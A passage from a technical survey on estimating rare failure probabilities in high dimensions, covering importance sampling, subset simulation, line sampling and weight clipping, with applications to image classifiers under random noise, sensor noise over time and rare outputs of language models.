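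In a mixture of Gaussians, the covariance problem arises for every component. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) restricts the components to low-rank covariance structure and fits them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning draws to components and refitting each component. A structure with k directions in d dimensions has roughly kd parameters. These are still estimated from the same weighted draws, so having fewer parameters reduces the noise but does not remove a dominant weight.

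Covariance shrinkage keeps all the parameters but pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) blend the new covariance estimate with the previous one and add a multiple of the identity. When the ESS falls below half the number of draws, they also temper the weights before fitting, raising each to a power below one. This makes the fit less dependent on the draws with the largest weights but biases the fitted proposal. The final estimate of p uses the untempered weights.

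Helal and Elvira report a root-mean-square relative error of 3.3% on a problem with two inputs and three failure regions, using six proposals and 200 draws from each per iteration. A competing cross-entropy method with the same settings had an error of 37%. This shows an advantage in finding separate failure regions, but a problem with two inputs does not test how well shrinkage works in high dimension.

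The shrinkage in their first update adds a tenth of the average variance in every direction. If the fit were otherwise perfect, this excess would multiply the second moment by 1.5 with 100 irrelevant inputs and by 63 with 1,000. The added term shrinks with each iteration, so the effect on later proposals should be smaller. Shrinking towards the identity without adding variance would avoid the problem, because the identity is the correct covariance for the irrelevant inputs.

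Neural networks can represent failure regions that no small family of densities can fit. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and colleagues (2023), in *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling*, use a variational autoencoder as the proposal. One network compresses each input to a few latent variables, and another turns latent variables into the mean and variances of a Gaussian over the inputs. Averaging over the latent variables gives an infinite mixture of Gaussians. The distribution of the latent variables is also a learned mixture, so the proposal can cover several failure regions.

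Demange-Chryst and colleagues report that this family is much more efficient in high dimension than Gaussians or Gaussian mixtures, and they apply it to two problems with several separate regions. However, the networks' training objective still multiplies each draw's contribution by its importance weight, so a few heavily weighted draws can dominate the training just as they dominate a covariance estimate. The final weights are also harder to compute because the proposal's density is an integral over the latent variables with no closed form.

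In the directions irrelevant to failure, a projected Gaussian keeps the variances of f by construction. A more flexible density, such as an autoencoder's, also has to reproduce those variances closely from the training draws.

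## Which methods avoid large weight ratios, and at what price?

Some methods avoid large weight ratios by replacing one large change of distribution with many small ones. Others replace the weights with conditional probabilities that the analyst can calculate or estimate by counting samples. Most of these methods need more runs of the system than importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal, but the analyst doesn't have to find that proposal first.

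### Subset simulation

Au and Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It writes a small failure probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1}),

where each region F contains the next and the last is the failure region. To define these regions, the analyst needs a graded failure score, a number that shows how close each run came to failing. In the running example the score is the first coordinate, and the system fails when it exceeds 4.5.

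Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, set out the algorithm. With 1,000 draws per level and conditional probabilities of 0.1, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from f, run the system on each and find the score that the top 100 exceed.
2. Start a Markov chain from each of those 100 inputs and take nine steps, never going below that score. This gives 1,000 inputs that follow f conditioned on exceeding it.
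3. Find the score that the top 100 of these inputs exceed, and repeat step 2 from there.
4. When the next score would pass the failure threshold, count the fraction of the current inputs that fail.

For p = 3.4 in a million, the ideal thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. Of the inputs beyond 4.26, 34% also exceed 4.5. The six levels therefore give 0.1⁵ × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, using 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. Each factor is a simple fraction of the draws, so the method computes no importance weights.

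The Markov chain could reintroduce density ratios. The classic Metropolis algorithm adds a random step to the current input and accepts the result with a probability that depends on f(new)/f(old). With many inputs, this ratio behaves like a degenerate importance weight. If each coordinate's step is standard normal and the chain starts from a draw from f, the algorithm accepts 14% of moves with 10 inputs, but only about one in 400,000 with 100. Shorter steps restore the acceptance rate but make the chain move slowly. Papaioannou and colleagues quote an efficiency of 0.331/d for the best step length, so with 1,000 inputs, about 3,000 states are as informative as one independent draw.

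Au and Beck accept or reject each coordinate separately. Papaioannou and colleagues propose a simpler move that multiplies every coordinate by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a fresh standard normal value. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, an input that follows f still follows f after the move. The chain can therefore accept the new input if its score is high enough, and otherwise repeat the old one, without evaluating f. On the flat boundary, the first coordinate moves the same way with ten coordinates or a million. In their tests on a flat boundary, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy was similar in every dimension tested.

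### What subset simulation costs

The main cost comes from correlation between successive states of a chain. If level j has conditional probability P_j and N draws, its squared relative error is

(1 − P_j)/(N · P_j) · (1 + γ_j),

where γ_j measures the correlation and is zero for independent draws. The squared errors of the levels roughly add up. With 1,000 independent draws per level, the running example would have an error of 22%.

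Correlation between draws makes the error larger. Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou, in *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability*, tested subset simulation on a two-input problem with p = 0.42%. The error was 19% with 1,000 draws per level, while independent draws would have given 14%. The later levels therefore had about 2.6 times the variance of independent sampling. The same factor would raise the error in the running example to 33%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 60,000 runs. That is far fewer than the 29 million needed for plain Monte Carlo, but over a hundred times the 510 needed with the proposal centred on the design point.

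A smaller p requires more levels and, to keep the total error the same, more draws per level, so the number of runs grows roughly as the square of log(1/p). If the correlation stayed the same, a probability of one in a trillion would take about 290,000 runs, compared with 100 trillion for plain Monte Carlo. But the correlation can get stronger at deeper levels. With the factor of 0.8, the chain accepts only about one move in seven at the last level of the running example. Papaioannou and colleagues therefore adjust the factor during the run to keep acceptance near 44%, which reduced the error in their experiments without extra runs.

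The chains also limit parallel computing. With 1,000 draws per level, the 5,500 runs must take place in 46 successive batches, and every batch after the first contains only 100 runs. However, the chains need no warm-up period, because their starting points already follow the right distribution.

More seriously, the score can lead the chains towards the wrong failures. The documentation page *Subset sampling method*, from the reliability software library OpenTURNS, cites counterexamples by Au and Wang (2014) and Breitung (2019) in which subset sampling does not converge to the true failure probability.

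For example, suppose the system also fails whenever its second coordinate exceeds 4, but until then the score depends only on the first coordinate, so it does not change as the second approaches 4. The true failure probability is now 35 in a million, about ten times higher. Each of the 5,500 runs has at most about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being the first to find the new failures, so at least five studies in six miss them. Their estimates are all still close to 3.4 in a million, so repeating the study would probably not reveal the error.

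### Many small changes of density

Tempering still uses importance weights but keeps each one small. The analyst chooses a sequence of distributions leading from the proposal to the target and moves the draws along it. Naesseth and colleagues describe the usual version in Bayesian statistics, which starts from the prior and raises the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1.

For the proposal that is 10% too wide in each of 1,000 coordinates, going to f in one step gives weights with a second moment of 4.4 million. Reducing the standard deviation from 1.1 to 1 in four steps, through 1.074, 1.049 and 1.024, lowers the second moment to about 3.0 per step. Estimating the total probability of f as the product of the four average weights, with a 10% error, then takes about 790 independent draws per step, or about 3,100 in total, compared with 440 million for the single step.

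In practice, the analyst can't draw independently from each intermediate distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo instead reweights the draws at each step, moves them with a Markov chain and resamples them when the weights become too uneven. Without resampling, the method is called annealed importance sampling, and each draw's final weight is the product of its step weights. If every move produced an independent draw, this product would have a second moment of about 76 in the four-step example and 2.5 with 20 steps.

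With 10,000 inputs, those 20 steps would give a second moment of about 8,000, while 200 steps would again give 2.5. The number of steps therefore has to grow in proportion to the dimension to keep the second moment constant. This may not hold when the moves come from a Markov chain.

### Does the number of steps become prohibitive?

Bickel and colleagues conjectured in 2008 that tempering would be impractical for particle filters in truly high-dimensional systems because it would need too many intermediate steps. Beskos, Crisan and Jasra quote this conjecture in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* (2011) and respond to it with a theorem.

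Sequential Monte Carlo samplers can raise the target density to a power that increases to 1 in d equal steps. For a fixed number of particles N, the ESS then converges to a random value strictly between 1 and N as d grows. The amount of computation is proportional to N · d², because each of the d steps updates d coordinates of every particle. With d^a steps instead of d, the ESS falls to 1 if a < 1 and rises to N if a > 1.

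The reason is the same as in the Gaussian example. With d steps, each coordinate contributes a variance of order 1/d to the log weight, so the d coordinates together contribute a fixed amount. If that amount is still large enough to leave the ESS close to 1, a few rounds of resampling help, and the number of rounds doesn't grow with d. For averages that involve a fixed number of coordinates, the error is at most a constant divided by √N, however large d is.

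The theorem requires the Markov chains to mix quickly. From anywhere in a central region, a single move must have at least a fixed probability of landing on a point drawn independently of where it started. Chains that start far outside this region must tend to return to it. The same constants must hold at every tempering step, and the moves must change smoothly from one step to the next. Beskos and colleagues also assume that the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and that the moves treat each one separately. They call these assumptions "certainly not weak". A target with several separate clusters in the full space can violate them, because a chain may take an extremely long time to cross between clusters.

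For moves that change all the coordinates at once, Beskos and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that computing time grows as N · d³ for a random walk and as N · d^(7/3) for a method that uses gradients. They also cite simulations of models with over 1,000 dimensions that took just over an hour.

The theorem shows that the number of steps need not grow exponentially for at least one class of problems. It does not settle the original question about particle filters, since Beskos and colleagues leave time-dependent problems to future research. Even linear growth could be impractical for a weather model with a million variables, because every particle would need a million successive updates for each new set of observations.

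Estimating a failure probability often takes fewer steps. The d steps are necessary when the starting distribution differs from the target in every coordinate. Subset simulation starts from f, which already matches the distribution of failures in the directions that don't affect failure, so its number of levels depends on p and not on d.

### Tempering towards failure

Sequential importance sampling for failure probabilities also starts from f. Papaioannou and colleagues replace the failure indicator with a smooth function of the score, which they bring closer to the indicator in stages. Like Breaz and colleagues, they choose each stage so that the standard deviation of the weights is about 1.5 times their mean. They resample the inputs in proportion to these weights and then move them with a Markov chain. The product of the average weights gives the probability under the last smooth function,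 and a final importance-sampling step corrects for the difference between that function and the indicator.

Each weight is the ratio of two smoothed indicators at the same input. The density f cancels, so errors in the irrelevant directions cannot accumulate. Subset simulation is the special case in which the indicators are sharp and every weight is either zero or the same constant.

In the smooth version, the resampled inputs follow the next distribution only approximately, so the chains need several steps to approach it. On the two-input problem with p = 0.42%, moving each of 1,000 resampled inputs once gave an error of 29%, compared with 19% for subset simulation with the same average number of runs. Running 100 chains for ten steps each also gave 19%. Discarding five initial steps from each chain reduced the error to 16% but required extra runs. On a problem with four failure regions,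 the errors were 49% with single moves, 23% with subset simulation, 21% with ten-step chains and 17% with the initial steps discarded.

Another test used a flat boundary with different numbers of inputs. The error grew with the dimension under ordinary Metropolis moves but not under moves that preserve f. The test only went up to about 18 inputs, so the fact that f cancels from the weights is stronger evidence about high dimensions.

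### Line sampling

Line sampling calculates the probability exactly in one direction and samples the others. Papaioannou and colleagues trace it to work by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz in 1988 and Koutsourelakis and colleagues in 2004. The analyst chooses an important direction, usually the one towards the design point, and then:

1. draws an input from f and discards its component in that direction;
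2. searches along the line through the remaining point, parallel to the chosen direction, for the distance c at which failure begins;
3. computes the failure probability on that line, Q(c), from the normal distribution;
4. averages these probabilities over many lines.

Line sampling draws the other coordinates directly from f, so it has no weights that can degenerate. If the search finds every crossing, the estimate is unbiased, and the variance from one line is no larger than that from one draw of plain Monte Carlo. However, each line needs several model runs to locate the crossings.

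With a flat boundary and the exact direction, every line crosses at 4.5 and a single line gives p exactly. With the wrong direction, the crossing distance varies from line to line:

| Angle between the chosen direction and the right one | Lines needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 10° | 90 |
| 20° | 930 |
| 30° | 8,900 |
| 45° | 200,000 |

*Flat boundary at distance 4.5, any number of inputs.*

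The dimension matters only because it makes the direction harder to find. If the analyst estimates the direction from the mean of 500 actual failures, the estimate is typically off by about 5° with 100 inputs, which requires about 20 lines, and by about 17° with 1,000 inputs, which requires about 450.

Line sampling also works well for the boundaries that curve away from or towards the origin with a radius of 200. At d = 1,000, the unit-covariance Gaussian at the design point needed 30,000 runs for the boundary that curves away and 5,900 for the one that curves towards the origin. Line sampling needs about 85 and 7 lines, or roughly 430 and 35 runs at five runs per line. It does not require calculating the curvature, because the search finds the boundary where the inputs actually lie. The example is favourable to line sampling because the boundary curves equally in all directions around the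 chosen direction.

The method fails when no single direction leads to most of the system's failures. If the system also fails when its second coordinate exceeds 4.5, lines parallel to the first axis reach that region only when the original draw lies in it. This happens once in 294,000 draws, so a study with a few hundred lines would almost always report half the true probability. The analyst can treat each known failure region separately and correct for overlaps, but the estimate will still miss unknown regions.

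### Clipping and transforming the weights

The remedy that takes the least computation is to change the weights and keep the proposal. Koblents and Míguez (2012), in *A population Monte Carlo scheme with transformed weights*, study an adaptive method for Bayesian problems in which degenerate weights make each new proposal worse. They found such degeneracy even with two unknowns when there were many observations. They either raise the weights to a power below one or clip the largest ones to a common threshold. Both changes raise the ESS, so more draws inform the next proposal.

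Clipped estimates provably converge to the right answer if the weights are bounded and the fraction of draws that are clipped tends to zero. With high probability, the clipped and unclipped estimates then differ by at most a constant times that fraction. The constant can be enormous. In the 1,000-input example with a proposal 10% too wide, the bound on the weights is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴¹.

Clipping the 316 largest of 100,000 weights in that example would typically give an estimated total probability of 0.11 instead of 1, because the largest weights represent most of the nominal distribution. The ESS would be about 1,300, which wrongly suggests an error of only 3%.

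Clipping can make the estimate worse even when the weights are well behaved. With the proposal centred on the design point and 510 draws, clipping the 23 largest weights reduces the random error in p from 10% to 8.4% but makes the estimate about 10% too low on average. In a safety study, this bias makes the system look safer than it is.

Clipping is much less risky when the analyst uses it only to fit the next proposal, as Helal and Elvira do with tempered weights. In a related compromise, Koblents and Míguez transform the weights only while the ESS is below a chosen limit.

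| Method | Gradients | Sequential runs | Graded failure score | Cost as d grows | Cost as p shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | No | Yes, within and between levels | Yes | Roughly constant if the moves preserve f | Roughly the square of log(1/p) |
| Sequential importance sampling from f | No | Yes, within and between stages | Yes | Roughly constant if the moves preserve f | Similar to subset simulation |
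| Tempering from a proposal that is wrong in every coordinate | Optional | Yes, about d steps | No | d² if the chains mix quickly, under the assumptions of Beskos and colleagues | Depends on the target |
| Line sampling | Helpful for finding the direction | A few per line, plus the search for the direction | Helpful | Constant once the direction is known | Constant for a flat boundary and exact direction; otherwise grows |
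| Weight clipping | No | No | No | No extra runs, but the bias can grow | No extra runs, but the bias can grow |

*What each method requires, and how its cost changes for a fixed relative error. For weight clipping, the last two columns describe the bias at a fixed number of draws.*

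## What happens when the input is an image with random noise?

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and an analyst wants the probability that it will mislabel the image when random noise changes every pixel. A 224 × 224 colour image gives the classifier 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. The analyst specifies the noise, so the nominal density f is known exactly, unlike the density of real camera images.

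When the noise is Gaussian and measured in units of its standard deviation, f is a standard Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions. The failure region contains every noise pattern that leads to a wrong label. If the software clips pixel values to a fixed range, the clipping counts as part of the system, and the importance weight is computed from the noise before clipping.

### A small error in every pixel

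By the Gaussian formulas, a proposal that is 1% too wide in every pixel has a second moment of about 5 × 10¹². A proposal with the right width but a mean that is off by 0.01 standard deviations in every pixel has a second moment of about 3.4 million. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels out of 255, each of these errors is a tenth of a grey level, which is smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. To keep the second moment below 2, the width must be within 0.15% of the correct value if the mean is exact, or the mean must be within about 0.002 standard deviations if the width is exact.

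The wide proposal does so badly because the length of the noise vector, meaning its overall strength, hardly varies. *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) notes this for Gaussian noise on an image patch. Here the length is about 388, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, while noise that is 1% too wide has a length of about 392.

Importance sampling is even more sensitive to a mismatched proposal when the noise is uniform. If f is uniform between −ε and ε in each coordinate and the proposal is uniform over a range 1% wider, a draw has nonzero weight only if it stays inside the original range in all 150,528 coordinates. The second moment of the weights is 1.01¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10⁶⁵⁰. A proposal with a slightly narrower range than f would never produce some of the failures.

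Errors of this size are hard to avoid when the analyst learns the proposal from samples. The average of 10,000 failing noise patterns is off by about 0.01 standard deviations in each pixel, so centring the proposal there produces the factor of 3.4 million. Reducing this factor to 2 would take about 217,000 failures. A full covariance matrix would have 11 billion separate entries to estimate.

### Shifting the noise in one direction

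A neural network's gradient can also be used to build a proposal. The gradient takes little compute and gives the direction in which a small change to the image brings it closest to a wrong label. An adversarial attack follows such gradients to find a small change that causes an error. With Gaussian noise, the shortest such change is the design point, so an attack can replace a structural engineer's search. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package for estimating how often noise makes neural networks fail, uses adversarial attacks to find the design point. Both its first-order reliability method (FORM) and its importance sampling start from that point.

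Suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies 4.5 standard deviations from the clean image. The analyst adds the design point to every noise pattern. The proposal then differs from f in only one direction, so the second moment of the failure-restricted weight is 6.1 and about 510 runs are enough, the same number as with ten inputs.

This shift is slightly larger than the harmful one. Spread over the whole image, a shift of 4.5 changes each input by about 0.012 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for the mean error above. The adversarial shift moves the noise towards the failures. A shift of the same length at right angles to it produces no extra failures and multiplies the second moment by 620 million.

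The geometry also explains why a classifier can be easy to attack but rarely wrong under random noise. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, cite evidence that random noise must be larger than an adversarial change by a factor of order √d to cause an error. For this image, √d is 388. Random noise of length 388 typically moves the image only one unit in any given direction, whereas an attack moves it entirely in the direction that causes the error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews related proofs that, under mild conditions, almost every image with enough pixels has an adversarial example, even if the allowed change per pixel shrinks towards zero.

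### When the attack misses the nearest error

Attacks aim to cause an error, and the error they find need not be the nearest one. Suppose an attack stops on the flat boundary at distance r from the clean image, while the nearest error is at distance b. Part of the shift is then sideways, with squared length r² − b², and

second moment of v = 6.1 · exp(r² − b²) for b = 4.5.

| How much further the attack's error is than the nearest one | Runs for a 10% error |
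|---|---|
| 0% | 510 |
| 5% | 4,800 |
| 10% | 43,000 |
| 20% | 4.5 million |
| 25% | 54 million |
| Plain Monte Carlo, for comparison | 29 million |

*Flat boundary at distance 4.5, Gaussian noise, any number of pixels. Errors are root mean square.*

The 25% row corresponds to a common attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This keeps the largest change to any pixel as small as possible, but not the total length of the change. If the gradient's components are roughly normally distributed, the attack reaches a flat boundary at a point 25% further away than necessary, and the resulting proposal is worse than plain Monte Carlo. Correcting the direction takes little compute when the boundary is flat, because the gradient at the boundary gives the right direction. On a curved boundary, the search may need many corrections.

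Rarer failures require more precision. At a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, a flat boundary lies 8.1 standard deviations away, and overshooting by 10% multiplies the second moment by about a million.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) tested this approach on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 inputs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 inputs). They compared it with FORM, its second-order counterpart SORM and the cross-entropy method, and report accurate estimates for a variety of models. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that classifiers usually process at 224 × 224 pixels. In the 2024 thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*,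 Tit also stresses how hard it is to apply traditional reliability methods to such data.

The number of pixels alone does not explain the ImageNet limit, because a perfect shift works equally well with 784 input dimensions and with 150,528. Other wrong labels and curved boundaries are more likely causes, but we can't tell from the flat-boundary arithmetic how much each contributes.

### Other labels and curved boundaries

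An MNIST digit has nine wrong labels and an ImageNet photograph has 999, and each wrong label may have its own adversarial direction. If two wrong labels are equally likely, with flat boundaries at distance 4.5 in perpendicular directions, a proposal shifted towards only one of them will almost always give an estimate of about half the true failure probability, and the weights will look normal. With nine such labels, the estimate would be about a ninth of the true probability.

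A mixture with one shifted component per wrong label solves this problem, as it does for structures with several design points, but the analyst has to run an attack for every label. One attack per label may not be enough, because a label can have several separate failure regions. Bai, Huang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the dominating points of a failure region defined by a neural network or a random forest. These points are the locally most likely failures that a mixture needs to cover. Exact searches need much more computation for large networks. Even deciding whether a network makes an error within a given region is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

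Curvature is a greater danger with 150,528 inputs than with 1,000, because slight bends add up over more directions. With 1,000 inputs, a radius of curvature of 200 moved the boundary from 4.5 to 2.0 where the inputs lie and raised the failure probability to 2.3%. Here a radius of 30,000 has the same effect, and it would be hard to tell such a boundary from a flat one with an attack. The boundary barely moves if it bends this slightly in only a few directions, or if inward and outward bends cancel.

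Uniform noise produces this effect even with a linear classifier. To apply the Gaussian theory, analysts write the noise in each pixel as ε(2Φ(x) − 1), where x is a standard normal variable and Φ is its distribution function. At the clean image, where x = 0, a unit change in x moves the pixel by 0.80ε. But uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of only 0.58ε, because the transformation flattens away from zero. If the adversarial direction is spread evenly over the pixels and the design point is at distance 4.5, the boundary is 6.2 standard deviations away.

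FORM then gives a probability of 3.4 in a million, about 14,000 times the true value of 2.5 in ten billion. Importance sampling centred on the same design point corrects this overestimate and needs about 12,000 draws for a 10% error. The shift is somewhat too short, but it still changes the distribution in only one direction.

An analyst can look for such problems by starting from noisy images instead of the clean one and moving each along the adversarial direction until the label changes. Line sampling already performs this search. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, the average distance to the boundary along this direction equals the distance from the clean image. A large difference means the boundary has moved.

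### Splitting on image classifiers

Before researchers used importance sampling along the directions of adversarial attacks, they used splitting, the approach behind subset simulation. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) rejected the cross-entropy method because it relies on importance sampling, which they call "well known to scale poorly". That objection is fair for a proposal with a fitted mean and covariance for every pixel, but not for one that only shifts the distribution in a single direction.

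The failure score is the largest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one, so an error occurs when the score reaches zero. The noise is uniform around one image, and random-walk Markov chains move a set of noisy images towards higher scores. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 10,000 noisy images, kept the highest-scoring tenth at each level and moved each image up to 1,000 or 2,000 times per level. With 1,000 moves, each tenfold decrease in the error probability takes about 10 million network calls, so estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 100 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a trillion calls to estimate it with 10% relative error.

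The estimates agreed closely with plain Monte Carlo runs of five billion samples wherever failures were common enough to compare. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input values per image as MNIST and needed more moves per level for similar accuracy. Webb and colleagues also tested a network of about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, but memory limits restricted them to 300 noisy images. Even with independent draws, 300 images would give a relative error of about 55% at p = 10⁻¹⁰, an error that is hard to see on a logarithmic plot spanning many powers of ten.

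*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests whether p is below a chosen limit instead of estimating p. The method repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring noisy image with a higher-scoring one, and it used only two noisy images at a time. On 100 ImageNet photographs per network, testing against a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ took between 1,037 and 1,537 network calls on average, depending on the network and the noise level.

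So few calls can support a decision but not an accurate estimate. With N noisy images and ideal moves, the relative variance of this kind of estimate is p^(−1/N) − 1. For N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁵, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of several hundred. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3,500 noisy images and, at 20 calls per replacement, about 2.4 million network calls. The test is conservative. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and a permitted wrong-approval rate of 1%, a network needs p of about 10⁻¹⁴ to pass half the time.

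In 2023, Tit and colleagues added gradients to the Markov chain moves to direct the chains towards errors. Their method smooths the failure score and tightens the smoothing in stages, much like sequential importance sampling from f.

| Study | Inputs | Failure probability | Network calls | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Several values, traced by varying the noise | Up to 600,000 per factor of ten in p | Plain Monte Carlo, for the more common failures |
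| Tit and colleagues, 2021, ImageNet | 150,528 | Above or below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,037 to 1,537 on average | Bound on wrong approvals, assuming ideal moves |
| Tit and colleagues, 2023, MNIST | 784 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Tens of thousands or more | Longer run of the same method |
| Tit and colleagues, 2023, ImageNet | 150,528 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Longer run of the same method |

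*Input counts for ImageNet assume images of 224 × 224 pixels.*

On the MNIST problem, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the reference value, while the gradient method needed ten. Their method also returned a failure probability of zero on one of the two ImageNet networks, even with large settings. On the other network, a random walk that preserves f underestimated the probability too, so preserving f is not enough if the chains rarely move towards errors. The study tested only one photograph per ImageNet network, and no independent estimate confirms the reference values.

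With Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, importance sampling along the right direction could estimate any of these probabilities with fewer than 1,000 draws, plus the calls needed to find that direction. Splitting uses far more calls, but it doesn't require a flat boundary or a known direction.

An attack can still succeed when the failure probability under noise is low. On a small collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the 2021 test approved nine cases that formal verification had not certified, even with the limit on failure probability set at 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues count these as false approvals. Webb and colleagues likewise advise against using their measure when an adversary chooses the input.

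More recent work addresses related questions. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests an upper bound on a network's mean squared error under noise, with high probability. The measure treats the network as a black box and takes little compute, but average error is a poor guide to rare failures. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims to estimate risk conservatively when the noise distribution is unknown.

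### Sensor noise at every time step

When a system runs over time, each sensor reading brings new noise. Ten readings taken 100 times a second for a minute make 60,000 inputs. A camera that records 30 images of 224 × 224 pixels per second produces 45 million inputs in ten seconds. The importance weight of a whole run is a product over time steps:

w = Π f(xₜ)/gₜ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the noise at step t, independent between steps under f. The proposal gₜ may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the analyst can push a vehicle's sensor noise in a different direction once the vehicle has started to drift.

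Small shifts accumulate if they continue for the whole run. Shifting one reading by 0.1 standard deviations at every step gives an ordinary second moment of about 10⁴³ after 10,000 steps. Shifting every step is wasteful when the failure depends on only a short stretch of noise.

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, and the system fails if the noise in any of 500 separate 20-step windows pushes it 4.5 standard deviations in a harmful direction. Shifting all the windows at once gives a second moment above 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, even for the failure-restricted weight. If the analyst instead picks one window at random for each run and shifts only the noise in that window, by about one standard deviation per step, the second moment is about 6. The weight must use the density of the whole mixture, because any of the 500 choices could have produced the same run. Au and Beck's method for linear structures uses the same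 principle.

Learned controllers make the harmful directions harder to find because each action affects later readings. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to produce whole runs that end in failure, and test it on five validation problems. Such a model can reveal several ways of failing, but estimating p by importance sampling also requires the density with which the model generates each run.

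*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a deep neural network to build an importance-sampling proposal for testing autonomous vehicles, and reports needing 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. The flat-boundary example gained a factor of 57,000, but its failure was very rare and the direction was known.

### Rare outputs of language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so there is no Gaussian noise to shift, but the weights multiply in the same way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a small language model ranks a particular rare token as most likely to come next, given inputs drawn from a specified distribution. One of their importance-sampling methods changes the distribution at each input position separately, using gradients to favour tokens that make the rare output more likely.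 The weight is the product, over all positions, of the token's original probability divided by its new one. If each position contributes a second moment of 1.1, the weight's second moment over 100 positions is about 14,000, so the changes have to be small or confined to a few positions. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the model's outputs before the final choice of token, and that both beat plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour in AI systems in its post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the internal activations of trained models, which vary continuously. It also describes work that steers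 a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then reweights the responses to the original model, which takes far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. Those weights multiply over the tokens of the response, so long responses carry the same risk of degeneracy.

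## What can be done when the distribution of real sensor data is unknown?

To compute an importance weight f(x)/g(x), the analyst needs the value of f at every draw. This is easy for artificial pixel noise because the analyst chose f, but nobody can write f down for the images, lidar (laser-ranging) scans or radar returns that a car records on public roads. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) calls a faithful probabilistic model of images, video or sound a "difficult (impossible?) objective".

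Plain Monte Carlo still works, because it needs only draws from f, and every recorded image is one. But when p is 3.4 in a million, estimating it with a 10% relative error takes 29 million independent images, and someone has to check the system's output on each. Subset simulation computes no weights, but its Markov chains must leave f unchanged, so the analyst would need a way to alter photographs slightly while preserving the distribution of real photographs.

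### Why an estimated density is not enough

If the analyst replaces f with an estimate f̂, the weights can be computed, but importance sampling then estimates the failure probability under f̂, not f. Suppose f is a standard Gaussian with 150,528 inputs, and f̂ is the same except that its standard deviation is 1% too large in each input. For a typical draw from f, the estimated density is too low by a factor of 2.7 million, because the small errors add up in the log ratio. The log of this factor has a standard deviation of 5.4 across draws.

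How much harm this does depends on the failure region. With a flat boundary at 4.5, f̂ gives a failure probability of 4.2 in a million rather than the true 3.4. If the system instead fails when the overall strength of the noise exceeds a limit, again with a true probability of 3.4 in a million, f̂ gives about 84%. Noise that strong is rare under f but ordinary under f̂, because the overall strength hardly varies between draws. For real images, the analyst usually can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

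The image density sometimes cancels out of the importance weight, so it doesn't need to be known. For example, if an analyst collects extra images at dusk, and they are otherwise like the dusk images in ordinary traffic, the weight of each dusk image is the share of dusk images in ordinary traffic divided by their share in the collection. The methods below rely on the same idea. They change the distribution of a few known variables and use a fixed program to generate the images or perception errors.

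### Sampling scenes and rendering them

One option is to choose a distribution over scene parameters, such as vehicle positions and weather, and render the images from them. The importance weight then depends only on the scene parameters.

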